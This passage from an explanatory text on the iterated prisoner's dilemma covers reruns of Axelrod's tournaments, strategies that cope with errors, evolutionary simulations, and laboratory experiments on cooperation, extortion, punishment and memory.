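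The reanalysis probably rewarded defection at the end of a match of known length, which the rules of the second tournament ruled out. In the published scores, each of those two programs earned 600 points against tit for tat, which earned 595. This happens if one player cooperates with tit for tat for 198 rounds and defects in the last two, since 198 × 3 + 5 + 1 is 600 and 198 × 3 + 0 + 1 is 595. Five points can decide the winner in a final among nice programs, where almost everyone earns nearly 600.

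Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by how many matches they had won, as most sports leagues do. Tit for tat came last, with no wins, and the two rankings were almost unrelated. Whether tit for tat is the best strategy therefore depends on the measure. But players who care only about their own payoffs have no reason to prefer a 241–236 win to a 600–600 draw.

### Rerunning the second tournament

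Axelrod ran his second tournament only once, so luck might have decided the result. The final tournament code is lost, but the submitted programs survive in Fortran, an early programming language. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got those programs running on modern computers and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. They used the match lengths Axelrod reported and inferred one missing from his account.

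Tit for tat came first in about 63% of the reruns, and a program by Otto Borufsen came first in about 31%. Seven other programs shared the remaining wins. Tit for tat averaged 2.878 points a round, almost exactly what it had earned in the original tournament, so the reconstruction seems faithful for that program. It is less faithful for Danny Champion's program, which dropped from second place to twelfth. Knight and colleagues found and fixed a bug in Champion's program that could carry a count of the partner's cooperative moves from one match into the next, but they could not tell whether the bug had affected Axelrod's results.

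Borufsen's program usually played much like tit for tat, with added rules for escaping from mutual defection and from taking turns to defect. Every 25 rounds, it checked how often its partner had cooperated and switched to defecting if the partner seemed random or very uncooperative. These refinements helped little against Axelrod's entrants, which cooperated in 75% of their moves on average.

The field was friendly partly because entrants knew that tit for tat had won the first tournament. Many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it, so the leading programs cooperated almost perfectly with one another. A simple rule that never defected first suited such a field and had little need for ways to handle difficult partners.

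To see how much this mattered, Knight and colleagues drew on a library of 209 strategies that had not been in the original tournament. They added every possible set of one, two, three or four of these to the original field, which made more than 78 million tournaments:

| Strategies added | Tit for tat won | Borufsen's program won |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 15% |
| 2 | 72% | 27% |
| 3 | 61% | 37% |
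| 4 | 75% | 22% |

These figures are shares of the possible additions, so they are not directly comparable with the 63% of reruns. The newcomers won fewer than 2% of the tournaments, even when there were four of them. A few new opponents could not change the field much because the other 63 players stayed the same.

When all 209 joined at once, making a field of 272, the best of the original entries was Borufsen's program in 16th place, so tit for tat finished lower still. Computers had trained eleven of the top sixteen strategies by repeatedly adjusting them to raise their scores. The leading strategies cooperated with one another but took advantage of weaker ones, which tit for tat cannot do. Axelrod had advised players not to envy the other's score and not to be too clever. Knight and colleagues concluded that the new winners fit different advice, which was to be a little envious, not to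 fear cleverness, and to adapt to how cooperative the other players are.

### How one mistake spreads

In Axelrod's tournaments, a program that chose to cooperate always did so. People and animals make mistakes, and tit for tat responds badly to them. Suppose A and B both play tit for tat, and A defects by accident in round 3:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's move | cooperate | cooperate | defect (mistake) | cooperate | defect | cooperate |
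| B's move | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | defect | cooperate | defect |
| A's payoff | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B's payoff | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

In round 4, B copies A's accidental defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They swap roles each round after that until someone makes another mistake. Each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

The next mistake restores mutual cooperation if the player who was about to defect cooperates instead. If the player who was about to cooperate defects instead, both keep defecting until another mistake returns them to taking turns defecting. They then need one more mistake to have a chance of restoring cooperation.

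When both players are equally prone to mistakes, a pair spends half of a very long game taking turns, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting. Each player's average is therefore

½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

They would get the same average by tossing a coin before every move. If mistakes are rarer, the average takes longer to fall that far but ends up no higher, because the mistakes that repair the damage become as rare as those that cause it.

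Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with a 1% chance that any move would be reversed, or about three mistakes in a match of average length. The average rate of cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and programs from the middle of the original ranking moved to the top. Borufsen's program came tenth, still ahead of tit for tat. The comparison is a little unfair to the original entrants, many of whom would probably have written more forgiving programs if they had known mistakes were possible.

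### Three ways to recover

Generous tit for tat sometimes lets a defection pass. The difficulty is to choose how often, because a player who forgives too readily invites exploitation. Suppose B always cooperates after A cooperates, and forgives A's defections with probability q. In a very long game, A can get 3 points a round by cooperating throughout. If A defects once and then goes back to cooperating, A gains 2 points immediately. B retaliates in the next round with probability 1 − q, and this costs A 3 points, since A gets 0 instead of 3. The defection therefore brings no gain when

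2 ≤ 3(1 − q),

which means q ≤ 1/3.

A could also defect in every round. B would then cooperate in a fraction q of the rounds, and A would average 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q, which is no better than 3 if q ≤ 1/2. The limit of 1/3 is stricter, so B can safely forgive at most one defection in three.

If the game may end after any round, B may never get the chance to retaliate, and the limit falls to 1 − 2/(3δ). This limit is about 0.26 when δ is 0.9, and zero when δ is 2/3, the threshold for tit for tat itself. In the donation game with very long play, both conditions give a limit of 1 − c/b. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) uses this value to define generous tit for tat.

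With a forgiveness rate of 1/3, two generous players retaliate twice on average after a mistake before one of them forgives. If 1% of their moves are mistakes, each averages about 2.97 points a round, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players. Generosity can help even when there are no mistakes. When Knight and colleagues combined Axelrod's field with strategies from a 2012 tournament, generous tit for tat with a forgiveness rate of 0.33 came third, one place above tit for tat.

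Under contrite tit for tat, if player A defects by accident, A accepts player B's retaliation and keeps cooperating. B then cooperates too, so there is only one retaliation. This requires A to know that the defection was A's own mistake. If B instead misreads a cooperative move as a defection, B's retaliation looks unprovoked to A, and neither player sees a reason to accept retaliation without retaliating in turn.

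A player using win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, repeats the last move after a win (a payoff of 5 or 3) and changes it after a loss (a payoff of 1 or 0). The next table shows how a pair of contrite players and a pair of win-stay, lose-shift players recover when player A defects by mistake in round 3. Each cell gives A's move and then B's, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

| Both players use | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
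|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrite tit for tat | C, C | D, C | C, D | C, C |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C, C | D, C | D, D | C, C |

Under win-stay, lose-shift, A gets 5 in round 3, so it defects again, while B gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperation. The pair loses 5 points because of the mistake, compared with 2 for a contrite pair and an average of 3 for a generous one.

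Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared all three repairs in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Generous tit for tat was very effective against players who had not adapted to noise, but contrite tit for tat did even better against players who had, because it restored cooperation faster.

Win-stay, lose-shift has a different advantage, which is that unconditional helpers cannot spread among its players as they can among tit-for-tat players. If a player using it defects by accident against someone who always cooperates, the defection brings 5 points, so the player keeps defecting. Its weakness is that it cooperates with a constant defector every other round. The defector gets 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, an average of 3, which is also what two win-stay, lose-shift players earn from each other. With Axelrod's payoffs, the strategy is therefore right at the threshold where defectors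 can invade. In the donation game, a defector averages b/2 against it, where b is the benefit of being helped, so the strategy resists defectors only if the cost of helping is less than half the benefit.

A strategy's success also depends on whether the players move at the same time. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* reports that win-stay, lose-shift can be evolutionarily stable with simultaneous moves if the benefit is large enough and mistakes are rare. When players take turns, as people who exchange favours usually do, no strategy based on the last round is both cooperative and evolutionarily stable if players make mistakes. In the alternating games in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, two win-stay, lose-shift players earned 106.5 points each and two tit-for-tat players earned 104.5. Two players using a more forgiving strategy, called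 Forgiver, earned 174.8, close to the 190 that unconditional cooperators earned from each other.

### Letting strategies evolve

A tournament measures how strategies do against a fixed set of opponents. In simulated evolution, the opponents change as successful strategies spread and new ones appear. Programs differ in the details, but the one in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* is typical:

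1. Give each of N players a strategy, such as a set of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round.
2. Have each player choose a partner at random, and calculate what both would earn per round in a very long game.
3. With probability μ, the mutation rate, give a player a new random strategy. Otherwise, compare the player's payoff with that of another player chosen at random, and decide by a weighted coin toss whether the first player copies the second.
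4. Repeat the last two steps for many generations, and record how often players cooperate.

A player copies another who earned Δ more with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ/2)), where β measures how strongly payoffs affect the decision. When β is 10, a player copies someone who earned 0.2 more about 73% of the time, and someone who earned 0.2 less about 27% of the time. Occasionally copying worse strategies can help a population escape a long period of mutual defection.

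In 1992 Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund simulated a population of players who responded to a partner's last move with different probabilities of cooperating. Defectors spread at first by exploiting players who cooperated too readily. As those players became scarce, strategies close to tit for tat took over, and generous tit for tat eventually replaced them. Tit for tat was thus more important for getting the population out of defection than as its final strategy.

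A year later the same pair ran longer simulations that included mutation. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) reports that win-stay, lose-shift was unexpectedly successful in these simulations. The strategy uses the player's own last move as well as the partner's, so it can correct mistakes and exploit unconditional helpers.

Baek and colleagues worked out why cooperation keeps breaking down when players can respond only to their partner's last move. They studied a population of 100 in which mutations were rare and 1% of moves were mistakes. In a population of defectors, a single tit-for-tat player had a 1.3% chance of eventually taking over, slightly more than the 1% chance of a strategy with no advantage. Once everyone played tit for tat, unconditional helpers had an advantage and could spread, because they avoided long rounds of retaliation after mistakes.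 Defectors then exploited the helpers, and the cycle started again.

The population consisted of defectors for about 62% of this cycle. Cooperation was easier to lose than to regain because a lone tit-for-tat player has no advantage among defectors, while a single unconditional helper has an immediate advantage among tit-for-tat players, as does a single defector among unconditional helpers.

When Baek and colleagues let strategies also depend on the player's own last move, win-stay, lose-shift could dominate for almost the entire simulation, provided helpers gave up little and payoffs strongly affected who reproduced. When helpers gave up nearly half as much as recipients gained, always defect became the most common strategy.

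### Large populations and frequent mutation

Results like these led many researchers to think that cooperation evolves only when help requires little from the giver and is valuable to the recipient. Nowak's August 2026 paper, *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, suggests that this impression came largely from small populations and rare mutations. With 100 players and one mutation per 10,000 updates, his simulations also ended with low payoffs in many versions of the prisoner's dilemma. With 1,000 players and one mutation per 100 updates, they reached the highest possible payoff in every version he tried.

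A one-round memory was enough for that. Nowak also simulated three related games: the snowdrift game, where a player does best by doing the opposite of the partner; the stag hunt, where a player does best by copying the partner; and the harmony game, where cooperating is always better. Strategies with a one-round memory often got stuck in the snowdrift game. With a two-round memory, players reached the maximum for all 289 combinations of payoffs across the four games. In games where taking turns yields a higher payoff than steady cooperation, the players evolved to take turns.

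Frequent mutation shortens periods of defection because it supplies the reciprocators that can end them. Its effect on periods of cooperation depends on population size. In a population of 100, it speeds up the drift towards leniency that ends cooperation, but in a population of 1,000, it can maintain a variety of cooperative strategies, which slows the drift. Nowak's simulations with 1,000 players and strong selection used a donation game in which helping required a large sacrifice. The population stayed cooperative almost all the time when the mutation rate was between 0.5% and 5%. At higher rates, mutation overwhelmed selection and the population settled between cooperation and defection.

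In populations of 1,000 or more, cooperation survived even when the cost of helping was 99.7% of the benefit, but this figure assumes that games never end. Two self-interested players would need to expect at least 333 rounds together to sustain cooperation at that cost, according to the threshold δ ≥ c/b. The result therefore removes an evolutionary obstacle to cooperation for partners who meet extremely often, but does little to remove it for people who deal with each other only a few times.

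### How much depends on the programmer's choices

The choice of strategies to include in a simulation can bias the result. Many models include only always cooperate, always defect and tit for tat. Two of these three are cooperative, so even if payoffs hardly mattered, players would cooperate more than half the time. García and Traulsen compared this set with one that contains every strategy that responds to the partner's last move. They found that using only the three strategies overstated how much cooperation evolves, though the difference was modest in their example. They recommend including every strategy of the same complexity and letting the simulation eliminate the poor ones, but the number of strategies becomes unmanageable as memory gets longer.

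The level of cooperation also depends on how a simulation handles mutation. Most simulations make every new strategy equally likely, whereas a real mutation or a new habit usually resembles what came before. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, tried other reasonable rules for mutation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a group game with punishment. Cooperation decreased in both games.

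Other mutation rules have the opposite effect. Baek and colleagues found more cooperation when new strategies tended to have probabilities close to 0 or 1, especially if mistakes were very rare. Nowak's 2026 simulations rely on a similar bias. Two-thirds of the probabilities in his new strategies were as close to 0 or 1 as the program allowed, and when he removed this bias, few games reached the maximum payoff. So his finding about large populations holds for a wide range of mutation rates, but not for every kind of mutation.

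*Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies* (Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami, 2010) found that the mutation rate, the length of memory and the rate at which new players replaced old ones could each switch the outcome between cooperation and defection. Brembs had noted in 1996 that changing any of the game's many parameters changes the result. A simulation can show what follows from a given set of strategies, population size and mutation rule, but the programmer has to supply all three. To find out which settings come closest to human behaviour, researchers have to observe how people choose and revise their strategies.

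## Laboratory games between two people

Laboratory experiments can check whether people cooperate when the proofs allow it, and whether they use the strategies that did well in simulations.

### Fitting an open-ended game into one session

A laboratory session has to end, and a known last round gives players a reason to defect throughout. In 1978 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan avoided this by letting chance end the game and telling players δ, the probability of another round. Most people seem to understand how long such a game is likely to last. When the economist Pedro Dal Bó asked participants how many rounds they expected, their answers averaged 1.96 when the correct figure was 2, and 3.81 when it was 4.

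Roth and Murnighan found that δ had only a weak effect on cooperation. Raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increased first-round cooperation from 19% to 36%, but in their 1983 follow-up, cooperation was highest at the middle value of δ. Several features of the design may have weakened the effect. As Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) note in *Facing the Grim Truth*, the participants in 1978 knew that their opponent followed a program, but not that the program was tit for tat. Only the best player won a prize, so earnings didn't rise in proportion to points. Participants also played only one game at each value of δ, which gave them little chance to learn.

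To see how much learning matters, Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the data from 15 later papers in which people played many games in a row, usually with a new partner each time. The data cover 32 combinations of payoffs and δ, 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. Almost three-quarters of the participants came from experiments that one or both of them had helped to run, but the main results also held in other researchers' data. From the pooled data, they estimated how often people would cooperate in the first round with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs:

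| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Roth and Murnighan, observed** | 19% | 30% | 36% |
| **Estimate for a first game** | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| **Estimate for a seventh game** | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| **Estimate for a fifteenth game** | 20% | 50% | 81% |

In participants' first game, the highest δ raises cooperation by only about 14 percentage points, close to what Roth and Murnighan observed. By the fifteenth game it raises cooperation by 61 points, because experience makes people cooperate less when δ is low and more when it is high. Fewer than half of the participants played fifteen games, so the last row is less reliable than the others, but the trend starts much earlier.

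Part of this learning depends on luck. People whose last partner opened with cooperation were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate at the start of the next game, even though their next partner was usually someone else. People were also about 6 percentage points more likely to cooperate after a game that happened to last 15 rounds instead of 5.

People often cooperate even when they know which round is last, although backward induction predicts that they will defect from the start. According to Rossetti and Hilbe, people learn to defect early if a game lasts only two or four rounds, but in longer games they usually cooperate until three or four rounds before the end. Mao and colleagues had people play ten-round games with changing partners over 20 days, and even at the end of the experiment, cooperation stayed high until round eight. Most people's moves fit a simple rule of cooperating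 up to a certain round unless the partner defects first. Kreps and his co-authors predicted roughly this behavior for players who suspect that a partner might be a reciprocator. Cooperation increases further when experimenters tell participants that some opponents may be computers playing tit for tat.

### When cooperation is worth the risk

The equilibrium threshold of 1/2 for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 assumes that players have no doubt about their partner. Economists allow for doubt with risk dominance, a concept that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed. In the simplest version, each player chooses between grim trigger and always defect. Cooperation is risk dominant if grim trigger does at least as well as always defect for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to choose either.

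The expected totals with these payoffs are as follows:

| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger earns** | 3/(1 − δ) | δ/(1 − δ) |
| **Always defect earns** | 5 + δ/(1 − δ) | 1/(1 − δ) |

Since the two columns are equally likely, grim trigger does at least as well if its row has the higher sum. The term δ/(1 − δ) appears once in each row and cancels out. Multiplying what remains by 1 − δ gives

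3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + 1,

so δ must be at least 0.6. For any prisoner's dilemma, the condition is

δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

Unlike the equilibrium threshold, this one depends on S. In the donation game it is 2c/(b + c). If the helper gives up 1 and the recipient gains 3, δ must be at least 1/2, compared with 1/3 for an equilibrium.

Dal Bó and Fréchette compared first-round cooperation in treatments that met this condition and treatments that did not:

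| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation is risk dominant** | 54% | 56% | 63% |
| **Cooperation is not risk dominant** | 36% | 16% | 20% |

The condition separates the treatments fairly well, but meeting it does not guarantee cooperation. Cooperation was risk dominant in three treatments where δ was 0.875. In the seventh game, 86% of participants cooperated in the treatment where cooperating alone was least costly, but only 30% and 35% did in the other two treatments, which were small.

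A more informative measure is how likely the partner must be to play grim trigger for cooperating to be the better choice. With the usual payoffs, the probability must be at least 50% when δ is 0.6, 20% when δ is 0.75 and about 6% when δ is 0.9. The last figure is the same 1/17 that tit for tat needed to spread through a randomly mixing population, because both thresholds depend on how often one meets a reciprocator. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high rates of cooperation only where a small chance of a cooperative partner was enough to justify cooperating.

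If people hold back because they doubt their partner, talking beforehand should help. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people in Britain play seven games against either another participant or GPT-5.2, an AI chatbot. Cooperation was risk dominant because δ was 0.8, above the threshold of about 0.65 for payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0. Without conversation, people cooperated with the chatbot in only 49% of rounds, although it nearly always opened with cooperation. One chat before the first round raised this to 84%, and a chat before every round to 85%.

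People who chatted before every round cooperated about 8 points less with another person than with the chatbot. The experiment had no comparison group of human pairs who could not talk, but in an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler, a chat before the game raised cooperation between people by 53 points. Anwar and Georgalos's participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but when a partner defected, they carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. So the conversations probably worked more by assuring each side that the other would cooperate than by making retaliation certain.

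### Playing against a known strategy

Even someone who trusts their partner has to work out whether cooperating will earn more than defecting. Duffy and colleagues isolated this problem by having 100 students play 24 games against a robot. They told the students that the robot played grim trigger, and showed them its next move before each decision. The students didn't have to guess what the robot would do, and they had little reason to feel generous towards it. Given the payoffs, the best policy was to cooperate in every round if δ was above 0.5 and to defect in every round if it was below.

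First-round cooperation rose from 9.5% when δ was 0.1 to 76% when it was 0.7, a steeper rise than in experiments between people. This suggests that doubt about the partner normally weakens the effect of δ. But only two of the 100 students followed the best policy in every game. More than half cooperated at least once after defecting earlier in the same game, which is pointless because the robot never cooperates again after a player defects.

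Other students cooperated at first and then defected, apparently because they were trying to guess the last round. When δ is above 0.5, this loses money on average, because the chance of another round never falls. Students who scored well on a test of careful reasoning were less likely to cooperate after defecting, but more likely to try to guess the last round. When people play each other, researchers may mistake defections based on such guesses for distrust or a failure to reciprocate.

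### Inferring strategies from choices

A strategy includes responses to situations that may never arise, so a person's moves show only part of it. If two people cooperate in every round, each might be playing tit for tat, playing grim trigger, or always cooperating regardless of what the other does.

Dal Bó and Fréchette developed the most widely used method for inferring which strategies people use. The researcher lists candidate strategies and assumes that each person sticks to one but occasionally makes the wrong move. A computer then finds the share of people using each strategy, and the rate of wrong moves, that make the observed choices most likely.

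For example, suppose that over five rounds a partner defects only in round 2 and a participant defects only in round 3. A tit-for-tat player would do exactly this. An unconditional helper would do it only by making a wrong move in round 3, and a grim-trigger player only by making wrong moves in rounds 4 and 5. If 5% of moves are wrong, a tit-for-tat player is 19 times as likely to produce this sequence as an unconditional helper, and 361 times as likely as a grim-trigger player.

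If the list leaves out a popular strategy, the method will assign most of that strategy's users to the closest one listed. People also change strategy as they learn, so researchers usually leave out the early games. Researchers can instead have participants choose a strategy at the start and let a computer play it for them. This removes the need to infer strategies, but it may prompt people to plan in a way they otherwise would not. Dal Bó and Fréchette used both methods in one experiment and got similar results.

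Always defect, grim trigger and tit for tat together accounted for most players in 15 of 17 reviewed treatments, and for at least 70% in 11 of them. The mix varied with the payoffs. In one experiment, participants chose their own strategies for a game with a 75% chance of another round after each one (δ = 0.75). When mutual cooperation earned 32 points a round, 47% chose always defect, 10% grim trigger and 10% tit for tat. When it earned 48 points, always defect fell to 12%, while grim trigger rose to 35% and tit for tat to 30%.

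Win-stay, lose-shift was never common in these treatments, although it often wins in simulated evolution. Rossetti and Hilbe suggest that people may find it counterintuitive, because a pair recovers from a mistake only after both have defected, and a partner may struggle to see defection as friendly.

Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Strategies from Observations in Long Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Experiments*, found some behaviour resembling win-stay, lose-shift. They had 92 people in Brussels play 100 rounds with the same partner, then grouped them by their experiences and responses. They argue that experiments shorter than 25 rounds mostly capture people who are still learning. The payoffs may also have favoured this strategy. The temptation payoff was 4 instead of 5, so a constant defector would average only 2.5 points a round against win-stay, lose-shift, less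 than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

Two people may also choose the same strategy for different reasons. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, analysed an experiment in which 394 students chose from ten strategies in each of 25 games. In the first and last games, the students also estimated how common each strategy was. One student might always defect because she expects partners to choose at random, while another does so because she expects partners to defect.

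Almost half of the students began with beliefs close to the first student's, but fewer than a third held such beliefs by the last game. Meanwhile, the share whose beliefs and choices fitted only the model of someone who thinks one step further, and expects partners to respond to random play, rose from 20% to 33%. Many students fitted both models or neither, so this only partly explains how people choose. But it shows that people may defect because they misjudge what their partner will do, as well as because they want to exploit the partner.

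### Leniency when moves can go wrong

In most of these experiments, every move takes effect as the player intended. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012), a computer reversed one move in eight at random. Participants learned when it had reversed their own move, but not whether a partner's defection was deliberate. Games lasted eight rounds on average. A player who helped lost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment.

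At this error rate, a partner who always means to cooperate will defect one time in eight, but will defect in both of two consecutive rounds only one time in 64. Two defections in a row are therefore much better evidence of bad intent than one. Accordingly, where cooperation could be an equilibrium, participants cooperated 63–77% of the time right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in similar games without errors. They were also somewhat more willing to try again after cooperation had broken down.

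In games with errors, the most common cooperative strategies were tit for two tats, a variant of it that retaliates twice, and versions of grim trigger that wait for two or three defections. Few participants used plain tit for tat, which copes badly with errors. About 65% of participants used strategies that looked back more than one round, compared with 28% in games without errors.

When the benefit of cooperating was highest, people cooperated in 78% of rounds without errors, 82% when the computer reversed one move in sixteen and 59% when it reversed one in eight. This suggests that people can cope with occasional mistakes, but that frequent ones damage cooperation. Cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones wherever cooperation could be an equilibrium, yet a substantial number of people in every treatment always defected. A team led by Colin Camerer successfully replicated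 the study in 2016, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

### People against extortioners

Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that people cooperate in repeated games mainly because they expect it to benefit them later. In an experiment by Reuben and Suetens, participants could choose one move in case the round was the last and another in case it was not. They defected more often in the last round, and few cooperated then even when they knew their partner had. In another study, people who gave more money to a stranger were not more cooperative in repeated games where cooperation could be an equilibrium.

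Researchers can use Press and Dyson's extortion strategies to test whether people will also accept an unfair split because it pays. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students played 60 rounds against computer programs without being told what kind of opponent they faced. Half played against an extortionate program, and the other half played against a generous one that also rewarded cooperation but was not designed to outscore its partner.

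The extortioners outscored the students but earned less than the generous programs. The strongest extortioner, which was designed to gain three times as much as the student above the payoff for mutual defection, averaged about 19 euro cents a round, while the generous programs averaged about 24. It would have earned about 37 cents a round from a partner who always cooperated. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds against extortioners and 68% against generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one in thirty facing a generous program.

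Against the strongest extortioner, each 10-point drop in a student's cooperation cost the student about 1 cent a round and the program about 3 cents. Hilbe and colleagues interpret this reduced cooperation as costly punishment. More than half of the students said a concern for equality had influenced their decisions.

Fairness may not be the whole explanation, because students playing an extortioner also had more difficulty discovering that cooperation earned them more. The strongest extortioner never cooperated in the first round or after mutual defection, so it would not cooperate until the student had cooperated alone, at a loss. The most generous program cooperated in the first round and 36% of the time after mutual defection. In a later experiment with more rounds, people knew they were playing a computer. They eventually cooperated about as much with extortioners as with generous programs,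 and extortion earned more. People may resist extortion less when they have time to learn and do not think that a person is taking advantage of them.

Some people try extortion themselves. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, found that players with more power than their partners could make those partners cooperate without cooperating as much in return. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) reports that extortion persisted when the player with the higher final score received a bonus.

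### Paying to punish a partner

Instead of defecting in return, a player can pay to punish a defector. In *Winners don't punish* (2008), Anna Dreber and three co-authors gave some pairs this third option besides cooperating and defecting. Punishing cost 1 unit and made the partner lose 4. Cooperating cost 1 unit and gave the partner 2 or 3, depending on the treatment, while defecting moved 1 unit from the partner to the player. The experiment had 104 participants, and δ was 0.75.

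Punishing someone instead of defecting left the punisher 2 units worse off and the target 3 units worse off. People cooperated more when they could punish, but they did not earn more on average, because the punishments used up the gains. The highest earners tended to answer defection with defection rather than punishment. Since participants chose whether to punish, this correlation does not prove that punishing caused the lower earnings. Still, two people who will probably meet again can already threaten to withhold cooperation, which costs less than punishing. In a larger group, withholding help also hurts members who have done nothing wrong, so punishment aimed at one person may be more useful there.

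### Small stakes, strangers and favours of fixed size

Participants in these games risk little money. Duffy and colleagues' students earned about $18 for an hour, including $7 for taking part, and Anwar and Georgalos's participants earned about £15, including £5 for turning up. Trusting the wrong partner costs a few pence or cents, so these results may be a poor guide to how people decide whether to lend a month's wages. Many participants are also students, who may trust strangers more or less than other people do.

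Partners in these games are anonymous and usually cannot choose each other or leave. Outside the laboratory, people often respond to a cheat by finding a new partner, and they can ask others about that person before taking a risk. They also know and like many of the people they help. An experiment with strangers leaves out most of the emotions that Trivers thought regulate exchange.

The favours also have a fixed size. A participant can help or refuse, but usually cannot return a slightly smaller favour, so researchers can learn little from these games about Trivers's subtle cheaters. The players do not have to compare different kinds of help, such as an afternoon of childcare and a lift to the airport. They deal with one partner at a time, often with earlier moves shown on the screen, whereas people with many friends and colleagues have to remember who helped them and how much.

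## Experiments on keeping track of favours

Reciprocating a favour takes memory and judgement that most laboratory games don't require. Suppose Ben lent his neighbour Ana a ladder in the spring, and in the autumn he asks her to help him move a piano. To reciprocate, Ana has to recognise Ben, remember the ladder and decide whether lending it was worth as much as an hour's lifting. If he has refused her something since then, she also has to judge whether he was unwilling or just busy.

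### Remembering who did what

In 1998 the biologists Manfred Milinski and Claus Wedekind had students play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some played without interruption, while others played the card game Memory between rounds. Most of the uninterrupted students used strategies resembling win-stay, lose-shift, which depends on both players' last moves. The rest used something like generous tit for tat, which depends only on the partner's last move. Generous tit for tat became more common when the card game interrupted play. Students who kept to the more demanding win-stay, lose-shift approach earned more in the prisoner's dilemma but did worse at Memory, so the two tasks probably competed for the same mental resources.

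Later experiments found little use of win-stay, lose-shift, so Milinski and Wedekind may have mislabelled some of the strategies. Distraction can also change behaviour without making anyone forget. In *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Mieth, Buchner and Bell, 2021), players who had to classify a continuous series of tones during the game cooperated less and punished defectors less.

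Stevens, Volstorf and colleagues (2011) tested memory on its own in *Forgetting constrains the emergence of cooperative decision strategies*. They showed 216 people in Berlin a series of simulated partners, each with a photograph, a name and a randomly chosen move. When a partner reappeared, the participant had to recall that partner's last move, earned 5 cents for a correct answer, and then saw a new move to remember. The name and photograph appeared every time, so recognising the partner was easy.

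People who tracked five partners made errors in 9.5% of trials. The figure was 22.5% with ten partners and 24% with fifteen. Since a pure guess is right half the time, an error rate of 24% is what one would expect from people who knew the answer in about half of the trials and guessed in the rest. How often they had met the same partner before made no difference. Meetings with other partners in between did, and even one roughly doubled the error rate. For people with ten or fifteen partners, the chance of an error after n such meetings was approximately

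1 − 0.92(1 + n)^(−0.08),

which is 8% when n is 0 and 24% when n is 10.

Errors this common would ruin tit for tat. If two tit-for-tat players each misremember the other's last move with probability m, the chance that either of them cooperates in round t is

½ + ½(1 − 2m)^(t − 1).

When m is 10%, this chance is 90% in round 2 and 57% by round 10. When m is 24%, it drops to 57% by round 4. In a long game it approaches 50% in both cases, as it does when players make mistakes in their moves.

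Stevens and colleagues also simulated populations of 99 players who began with nine different strategies and met ten partners for ten rounds each. With perfect memory, grim trigger won most often. When players forgot as often as the people who had tracked ten or fifteen partners, always defect took over in 83% of the simulations and grim trigger in the other 17%. Players then cooperated in 6% of encounters, compared with 13% when they had the better memory of people who had tracked five partners. Contrite tit for tat remained evolutionarily stable up to an error rate of 17% in a separate analysis, but in the simulations it could not take over from a starting share of one in nine.

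Stevens and colleagues concluded that people cannot be using tit for tat or related strategies because these demand too much memory. That seems too strong for people who deal mainly with one or two partners. The simulated partners also behaved at random, so a general impression of them was useless. Outside the laboratory, a neighbour who helped last time probably helped the time before as well, so it is often enough to remember that the neighbour is helpful. Some participants tried something similar by memorising only the cooperators, and one imagined them as members of a gang.

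The participants remembered defections no better than cooperation, which counts against the idea that people have a special memory for cheats. But half of all moves were defections, so defections were unsurprising. In *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations of Social Cooperation*, Mieth, Bell and Buchner (2016) had people play with partners who looked trustworthy or untrustworthy. They then tested separately whether people recognised each face and whether they remembered how that partner had behaved. People remembered cheating better when the cheat had looked trustworthy. When they could not remember, they tended to guess that a trustworthy-looking partner had cooperated, which benefits cheats who look honest. Both effects persisted when participants had a distracting task to do.

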